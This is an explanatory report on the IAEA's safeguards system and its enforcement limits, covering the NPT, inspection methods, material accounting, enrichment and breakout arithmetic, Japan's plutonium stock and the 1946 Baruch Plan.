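# IAEA enforcement powers and their record against Iraq, North Korea and Iran

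## What the IAEA is and what states promise it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, consist of inspections, measurements, and comparisons of a state's records with what inspectors find on site. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

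The agency has no troops and cannot impose sanctions. If it finds that a state has broken its promise, its strongest measure is to report the state to the United Nations Security Council, whose members then decide whether to act. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all breached their agreements with the agency, and the consequences in each case depended on what other governments were willing to do.

### Two routes to bomb material

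A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a very fast chain reaction. In practice, this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Getting either one is the hardest part of building a bomb, so safeguards mainly track nuclear material.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. About 0.7% of it is a slightly lighter form, uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share. Operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at high speed in a centrifuge. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more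 counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers prefer about 90%.

The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Removing 825 of the uranium-238 atoms leaves 175 atoms, of which 4% are uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Removing another 167 leaves 7 atoms of uranium-235 and 1 of uranium-238, which is close to weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the proportions roughly hold, so a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting that a bomb requires. To go further, its operators need to feed the product back in or rearrange the pipes between machines.

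Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, a plant dissolves the fuel behind heavy shielding and separates the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Here too, civilian and military plants do the same job, and the separated plutonium can go into fresh reactor fuel or into a weapon.

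Governments still argue over who should have these plants. Nonproliferation experts have criticized a planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia because it would not bar the Saudis from enriching or reprocessing, as Murphy reported in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was content with the deal's provisions for inspection, but even close inspection does not make an enrichment plant less able to produce bomb material.

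### The Statute of 1957

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in 1957. According to *Case Study*, von Knebel's history of the safeguards system, the founders had in mind something like a broker for nuclear assistance and trade under controls.

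Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA's aim is to help atomic energy do more, and sooner, for "peace, health and prosperity". The article then requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not further any military purpose. The Statute does not forbid members from building nuclear weapons.

A country can join the agency without opening its facilities to inspection. The Statute authorises safeguards on material and equipment that the agency supplies or supervises. The agency may apply safeguards to anything else only where states ask for them. Article XII grants inspectors broad rights, including access "at all times to all places and data" that bear on the material under safeguards. However, these rights apply only to the extent relevant to a particular project or arrangement, so the agreement with each state determines how much of this power inspectors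 have.

Early agreements covered very little. The first, in 1959, dealt with uranium that Canada was selling to Japan, von Knebel recounts. The Board approved a general system for smaller reactors in 1961 and extended it to reactors of all sizes in 1965. Through the 1960s more countries asked the agency to watch the reactors and fuel they were buying from abroad. Each agreement applied only to the items on its list, so a country could run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one without breaking any rule. Closing that gap required a promise covering a state's whole nuclear programme, which came in a separate treaty.

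### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its exit clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the text, which has eleven articles. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that meet this definition are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

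The treaty is usually described as a bargain. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons. In Article III, they agree to IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI, aimed mainly at the five nuclear-weapon states, obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

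One side of this bargain is much firmer than the other. A non-nuclear-weapon state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement no later than the day it joins, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months. Article VI has no timetable, and no body checks whether states are complying with it. The promise in Article II covers only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and the treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Article III provides for inspectors, but the treaty sets no penalty for a state they catch and does not mention noncompliance.

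Article X of the treaty, however, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare the text with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and show that the drafters took most of the wording from it. The drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to give reasons.

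Those additions give the Council warning and three months in which to respond, but no right to refuse the withdrawal. The withdrawing state judges its own supreme interests, and its exit can take effect without the Council or the other parties accepting its reasons. The notice period has also proved open to argument. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that when North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it maintained that an earlier notice had already used up the period and that no new notice period was required.

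Leaving the NPT also ends a state's standard safeguards agreement, which lasts only while the state is a party to the treaty. Until it leaves, the state has no right to suspend or end the agreement. The European Union made this point about Iran at the IAEA in June 2026, in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A government that wants to be rid of inspectors lawfully therefore has to leave the treaty first. Its withdrawal has some value as a public warning that something has changed, but it does not physically stop anything.

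Tightening the exit clause would be very difficult. An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board at the time. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they left the clause unchanged.

### Who reports, who decides and who can compel

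Under the Statute, inspectors report suspected noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all the agency's members.

The Director General is an international civil servant. The Board appoints him for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, but he works under the authority and control of the Board, which is made up of governments. He can say publicly that a state is blocking his inspectors, as Directors General have often done, but he cannot make the formal finding of non-compliance.

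The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board picks 13 of them, choosing the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced country in each region that those ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22, with seats set aside for each region. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds.

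Opponents of a Board resolution can argue and delay, but they cannot block it once a majority supports it. On 9 September 2026, for example, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, adopting a text sponsored by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

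The UN Security Council has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can make demands that bind every UN member, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. No other international body has that power over a state that has breached its safeguards agreement.

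The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance to a state in breach and ask for supplied equipment back, so von Knebel slightly overstates the case in calling the agency's own powers merely symbolic. But these are small losses for a government determined to have a bomb, and serious pressure has to come from the Security Council or from individual states. Because a permanent member can veto the Council's resolutions, it can protect itself or a friendly state from any binding measure, however clear the inspectors' evidence is.

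### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

What a state owes the inspectors depends on which kind of agreement it has signed.

| Kind of agreement | States | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 184 | All nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 (China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States) | Selected civilian facilities, from which the state may withdraw material |
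| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Only the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement names |

The figures start from the IAEA's count of the comprehensive agreements it was applying at the end of 2024, which was 182. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. The total leaves out North Korea, where the agency has an agreement but no inspectors. Equatorial Guinea appears to be the last party to the NPT without any agreement. The Board had approved a text for it by mid-2025, but the IAEA's legal record for the country (2026) listed no concluded agreement.

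Article III of the NPT calls for a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under this agreement, the state must declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the agency has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all of that material. Most states with such an agreement have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors wider access.

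Even under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state with hardly any nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. The original 1974 version suspended even the state's initial report of its material and the agency's right to verify anything there. The Board judged this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but 13 states were still using the old one in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any conclusion for those states.

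India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they never made the promise in Article II and did not breach it by building a bomb. Their item-specific agreements, an older type from the 1960s, do not cover their weapons programmes at all.

The five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty, but Article III requires only the other members to accept safeguards. Any inspections the five allow are voluntary, and are partly meant to show other countries that inspection need not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The agency's yearly conclusion about the five is therefore limited. For 2024 it found that material in the "selected facilities" had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way the agreements permit. The five, which also hold the veto in the Security Council, may keep their military programmes entirely outside inspection, while a non-nuclear-weapon state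 that took material out of safeguards to make a bomb would be in breach.

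## How inspectors check a state's declaration

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement sends the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material and facilities, then reports each change. Inspectors check these reports on site, and once a year the agency's staff decide what they can conclude about the state.

A state must begin full reporting of its uranium once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so the ordinary accounts don't cover mines and ore-processing plants. The state must also supply design information, which covers a facility's layout, the material it will hold and how that material will move through it. Inspectors use this information to decide where to measure and where to put cameras, and they visit the facility to check that it matches the description. Under the original rule, the state had to provide the information no later than 180 days before nuclear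 material was due to arrive. Under the current rule, a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### Balancing the books

Operators divide a plant into areas small enough that they can measure everything entering and leaving. From time to time, usually once a year, they take stock of what is there, and inspectors check the count. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the calculation that follows, known as the material balance:

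material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An area that starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg should then hold 450 kg. If the operators find 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

At most reactors and fuel stores, the material comes in separate, identifiable pieces, so the remainder should be zero. Any other figure means a mistake or a missing item. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas almost never reach zero. Some material sticks in pipes and filters, and every measurement is slightly off, so a plant may even appear to have gained material. Inspectors must therefore judge whether the remainder is larger than measurement error can explain.

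Inspectors judge a declaration against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so a bomb can contain less. The one dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium.

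At a very large plant, measurement error can be many times the significant quantity. The agency expects an error of about 1% in the balance at a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. That is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the agency accepts a false alarm in one year out of twenty, it should raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg is unaccounted for. Secretly removing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. The state would have to remove about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the agency's own measure, for that chance to reach 95%.

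The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even an error of 0.2% would be 16 kg, or two significant quantities. Balancing the accounts monthly instead of yearly helps more, because the plant handles about 667 kg a month and 1% of that is under 7 kg. The gain is smaller in practice, because operators must estimate the material still inside running equipment, and an instrument that always reads slightly high repeats its error every month. A state could also take a little at a time. At the largest plants, bookkeeping alone therefore cannot rule out that a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing.

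### How many items to check, and how soon

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every drum or fuel rod in a store, so they choose some at random. The number they need depends on how many items a cheat would have to falsify:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number falsified, β is the accepted chance of missing all the falsified items, and n is the number to check. A random sample of n items misses any particular falsified item with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all d of them with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

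If 10 of 100 items are false and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all ten, they need to check about 21. The rule is slightly cautious, because the exact chance of missing all ten with that sample is about 8%.

Inspectors do not know d, so they calculate how many containers a state would have to empty to get one significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If each container holds 0.8 kg, the state has to empty ten. If each holds 8 kg, emptying one is enough, and the formula requires inspectors to check 90 containers out of 100. A state can also skim a little from many containers. Each container then looks nearly right, so a quick radiation reading that would expose an empty drum may not detect the loss. To catch skimming, inspectors need more precise instruments or laboratory analysis of samples.

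Timing matters as well, because a state might turn stolen material into bomb parts before the next visit. The IAEA estimates how long the conversion would take if the factory and the rest of the weapon were ready:

| Starting material | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside spent fuel | 1–3 months |
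| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The agency uses estimates like these to set timeliness goals, which determine how often it checks each kind of material. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran of this goal and told it that a check of its stock was overdue. Even a timely check could come too late to stop a well-prepared state, since the table gives only one to three weeks for pure compounds. The goal makes early discovery more likely, and that risk may deter a state from trying.

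### Seals, cameras and outside evidence

Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared material is. Inspectors thread a wire or fibre-optic cable through a container's closure and join the ends with a seal, so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Electronic seals log each opening, while simpler ones carry unique markings that inspectors compare when they return. If the state agrees, cameras and radiation detectors can send their data straight to the agency.

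Seals also make it harder for a state to borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection so that inspectors count it twice. A state might also replace real fuel with dummies. To check spent fuel stored under water, inspectors look for the faint blue glow that highly radioactive fuel produces and dummies don't.

A broken seal does not prove theft, since a worker may have cut it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors have to measure the material again to check whether any is missing. If they cannot get in, they may lose continuity of knowledge, and pictures taken later cannot show what happened during the gap.

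Seals and cameras cover only places the agency knows about, but inspectors can find traces of work that the state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves tiny particles, and the mix of isotopes in them can show what material a plant has handled. Contamination could ruin the result, so inspectors work in pairs with kits packed in a clean room, and they can swipe their own hands and clothes before going in. A suspicious particle may have an innocent source, such as second-hand equipment from abroad, so the agency asks the state to explain it.

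Other evidence comes from outside the country. The agency compares one state's reported exports with another's reported imports. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. It has no spies, but governments pass it intelligence, and private groups sometimes make discoveries. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the agency, and some of its information proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such tips can lead inspectors to undeclared sites. But governments choose what to share, and the accused state can dispute the evidence's authenticity, as Iran did with some of the material behind the agency's later questions.

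### Where inspectors may go

The basic rules come from the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Safeguards apply to nuclear material "anywhere" under the state's control, but only for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The state must consent to the inspectors the IAEA proposes. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs about a facility, and the state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its premises for inspectors to read there.

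On a routine inspection, inspectors visit points in each facility that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. They usually give between a day and a week's notice, though they may make some visits unannounced. Teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) call the inspections "hardly surprising" and note that state officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not delay or obstruct them. This arrangement suits a plant whose whole inventory the state has declared, but is of little use for finding a secret plant.

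Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the agency may seek a special inspection to check a special report from the state, for example about a loss of material. It may also seek one if the information it has, including the state's explanations, is not enough for it to do its job. A special inspection can cover information and places beyond those open to routine inspections, including sites the state has not declared.

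Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency may then gain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree about whether it is needed, the dispute can go to arbitration. The Board of Governors can call on the state to grant access without delay, even before arbitration ends, if it decides that access is essential and urgent. The state then has a legal duty to open the site, but inspectors cannot force their way in. The agency has seldom used this power, and only North Korea, in 1993, has refused a special inspection outright.

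The Additional Protocol makes it easier for inspectors to reach places a state has not declared. The Board approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state that accepts the protocol must report on its uranium mines, its exports of specialised nuclear equipment and every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research even if it involves no nuclear material. These reports help the agency notice a programme before the programme receives any uranium.

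The protocol also allows visits known as complementary access. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit other places that the state has reported, such as mines and workshops, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Elsewhere in the country, they may ask to take environmental samples at a location they choose. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

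The agency may not use complementary access to systematically check everything a state reports, and the state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect military and commercial secrets. Sampling across a wide area needs separate approval from the Board. But the agency can use complementary access to investigate a small doubt before it becomes a public dispute, because such requests are routine, while a request for a special inspection is close to an accusation.

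### Weapons work without nuclear material

A bomb also needs precisely shaped explosives, a device to start the chain reaction and a design that works. Engineers can develop much of this with computer models and harmless substitute metals. The agency's authority over such work is weak because the agreements focus on nuclear material. Even the Additional Protocol's definition of reportable research covers only fuel-cycle work, such as enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, not weapons design.

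The agency can argue that weapons research suggests hidden nuclear material, which would fall under its authority. Military bases are not off limits if they may hold such material. But when the evidence concerns only explosives or calculations, the state can reply that the matter is outside the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran objected in 2008 that answering the agency's questions would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. The agency proposed ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not hand over the information. Only in 2014, after further negotiations, did Iran agree to provide information on alleged work with high explosives and on calculations of how neutrons behave in compressed material.

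### What the agency concludes each year

Agency staff then assess all the evidence about a state together, an approach the IAEA (2014) describes as considering the state's nuclear activities and capabilities "as a whole". They list the technically plausible routes to one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. For example, a state might secretly separate plutonium from declared spent fuel at a declared plant, then turn it into metal at a hidden site. Staff estimate how long each route would take, without guessing whether the state intends to follow it. Routes that take two years or less count as near-term. Inspectors check the shorter routes, and those that involve more sensitive material, more often and more thoroughly.

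At the end of the year the agency draws one of two main conclusions for a state with a comprehensive agreement. The narrower one is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This means the agency found no sign that declared material was diverted, but it leaves open whether the state has undeclared material. The second, known as the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the agency must also have found no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state, and the state must have the Additional Protocol in force.

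The IAEA reported these results for 2024 for states with comprehensive agreements:

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material did; evaluation of possible undeclared activities continuing | 61 |
| Declared material did; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| No conclusion, because of an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 |

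According to the European Union, the broader conclusion again covered 75 states for 2025, while the number still under evaluation rose to 63. The agency's staff have not yet seen enough to rule out undeclared work in those 63 states, but this does not mean that the agency suspects them of cheating.

The United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, writes that the conclusion "confirms" that declared material is in peaceful use and that there is no sign of anything undeclared. The part about undeclared activities is a judgement based on a search that found nothing, so it is only as reliable as that search. The agency can inspect some facilities less intensively in a state with the broader conclusion, so if the conclusion is wrong, the lighter checks could make the mistake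 harder to discover.

A state can also lose the broader conclusion. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because inspectors could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared, for reasons beyond its control. The agency still drew a conclusion for Ukraine and found no sign of a weapons problem. But it drew no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, including highly enriched uranium.

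## Why safeguards verify non-diversion and do not prevent nuclear latency

When the IAEA concludes that a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities, it is describing the past year, not estimating how fast the state could build a bomb if its government decided to. The ability to build a weapon quickly from lawfully held materials and skills is called nuclear latency. A state can declare everything, admit every inspector and still be only weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

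### What the rules leave open

Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors look for the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown". A state that enriches uranium to 90%, declares it and lets inspectors measure it has diverted nothing. Neither the agreement nor the NPT caps enrichment levels or stockpiles. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so a state may have a civilian reason to make it. Inspectors may suspect that a plant makes no economic sense, but the IAEA (1983) acknowledged that it has "neither the authority nor the means" to evaluate a state's future intentions.

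Article IV of the NPT protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that states use it consistently with their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, so a state that is building a bomb cannot rely on it. But the treaty does not define what counts as manufacturing a weapon, and enriching uranium comes many steps before assembling one. Article IV also does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many other states read it as covering both, while US officials have argued that it gives no specific right to enrich.

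A state may lawfully take nuclear material out of safeguards for some military uses. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may use enriched uranium to fuel a submarine. It must first make an arrangement with the agency and keep it informed of how much material is outside safeguards. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or see its classified details. No non-nuclear-weapon state had built a nuclear-powered naval vessel by 1983.

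Tighter limits require a separate decision. The Security Council can order a particular state to stop enriching, and the 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment for a time. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, but its safeguards agreement set no limit on enrichment. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, so it is not an example of a compliant state, but its uranium stock shows how much of the work towards a bomb a state can do without making weapons-grade material.

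### How close 60% is to 90%

Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained this much uranium-235:

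440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg

Iran's stock equals 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Rafael Grossi said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

The uranium would still need enriching from 60% to about 90%. That sounds like a third of the job, but it is much less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using this formula:

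separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P is the mass of the enriched product in kilograms, F is the mass of the uranium fed in, and T is the mass of the tails, the depleted uranium left over. The small letters p, f and t stand for the share of uranium-235 in each.

Suppose that operators want 1 kg of uranium at 90% and leave 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. Starting from natural uranium, at 0.711%, they need about 218 kg of feed and 192.9 units of work. Starting from uranium at 60%, they need only 1.5 kg of feed and 4.5 units. The other 188.4 units, or 97.6% of the total, went into reaching 60%. The same calculation for lower levels shows how early most of the work happens:

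| Uranium already enriched to | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 4%, ordinary reactor fuel | 66% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% |

The early stages take the most effort because they remove nearly all the uranium-238.

Producing one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,360 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but only about 126 from uranium already at 60%. A plant that would need a year to produce it from natural uranium could therefore do so from 60% in about nine days, once its operators had set up the centrifuges. They could go faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but this would use more of the stock.

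Those nine days are an estimate of breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The estimate depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched it is, and the number and quality of the state's centrifuges. Such estimates usually cover only known plants and stocks, so a secret plant could make the real time shorter.

Breakout time also ends well before a state has a finished weapon. Technicians would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal and shape it, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks if the rest of the bomb were ready. The IAEA pointed out in 1983 that a state with the material still has considerable work to do before it can set off a device, and more before it can turn that device into a missile warhead. For a state that has never built a bomb, this work could take much longer than the last stage of enrichment.

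Governments still watch breakout time closely because the work after breakout is harder to detect. Inspectors know where the declared uranium and centrifuges are, but after breakout a state could move a few dozen kilograms of metal to an unidentified workshop. If breakout takes nine days, the state could also complete it between two monthly inspections.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the clearest example of a state that complies with its obligations and could still get bomb material quickly. Plants in Japan, Britain and France have separated plutonium from its spent fuel for use in new reactor fuel. At the end of 2025 Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, with about 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). The plutonium in Japan alone amounts to more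 than 1,200 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The accounts for 2025 nearly balanced. Reprocessing plants ended the year with 3.2 kg unaccounted for, less than half a significant quantity, and the fuel fabrication plant had 0.5 kg more than its records showed. However, the plants separated no plutonium and made no fuel that year, so there was less movement of material to measure.

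Much of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium, as oxide powder or finished fuel. Chemists would have to extract it and turn it into metal, which the IAEA expects to take weeks for unirradiated material. Plutonium from power reactors is also harder to make into a reliable bomb than plutonium produced for weapons. About two-thirds of the stock in Japan consists of the isotopes that fission most readily. The IAEA still applies the same 8 kg threshold to power-reactor plutonium as to weapons plutonium.

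Japan's own law also restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and its policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific use. In 2018 it adopted a policy of reducing its plutonium stock. Yet the total was 44.4 tonnes at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and the amount inside Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes when fuel arrived from France for two reactors at Takahama. A future government could drop these policies without moving any plutonium, and inspectors would have no diversion to report.

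### The 1946 plan for international ownership

American planners had recognised this problem before the IAEA existed. In January 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, appointed five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of its thinking. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

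Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out to find a workable inspection system but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone could not provide security. They started from the fact that peaceful and military programmes involve much of the same work. If a government could make bomb material for peaceful purposes, its neighbours would have only its promise not to use it in weapons. Governments would then have reason to fear each other and to prepare in secret.

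They also doubted that inspectors could keep up. Controlling one uranium enrichment plant of the type the United States then used would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Few talented scientists would want such dreary police work. An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind, because its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

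Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from governments. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority conduct all "intrinsically dangerous operations", while countries did the safer work under licence with little inspection. According to another Atomic Archive extract, the authority would also own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out its purpose. The consultants hoped this would give other countries a clear warning in time to act.

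Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, took the proposal to a new UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of it but added penalties. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for swift and certain punishment and said no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. International ownership would make a violation obvious, but other countries would still have to respond in time.

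Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that governments would ban nuclear weapons first and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs before controls were working, partly because it feared the Soviet army in Europe. When the commission voted on 30 December, ten members supported the Baruch plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

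The dispute over the veto was probably not the main reason for the failure. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his files. Late in 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection bodies, but they would work within the Security Council system, where the veto would apply. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, the plan would have failed even if Baruch had dropped his demand on the veto. The Acheson–Lilienthal proposal for ownership failed with the Baruch Plan because it required the two strongest powers to hand over the technology they were racing to develop.

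### The case for a narrower mandate

The IAEA's system requires much less of governments, and the agency has defended it on that ground. According to the 1983 booklet, safeguards are meant to let honest states show that they are keeping their promises and to deter the others through the risk of early detection. Diversion should be risky enough that a government determined to have a bomb would choose another route, such as leaving the NPT openly, which would alert everyone, or building secret plants, which would be slow and expensive.

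This argument depends on what happens after detection. The IAEA conceded that detection might matter little to a state that expected no effective sanctions. Warning is also less useful when breakout time is short, because other governments have less time to agree on a response.

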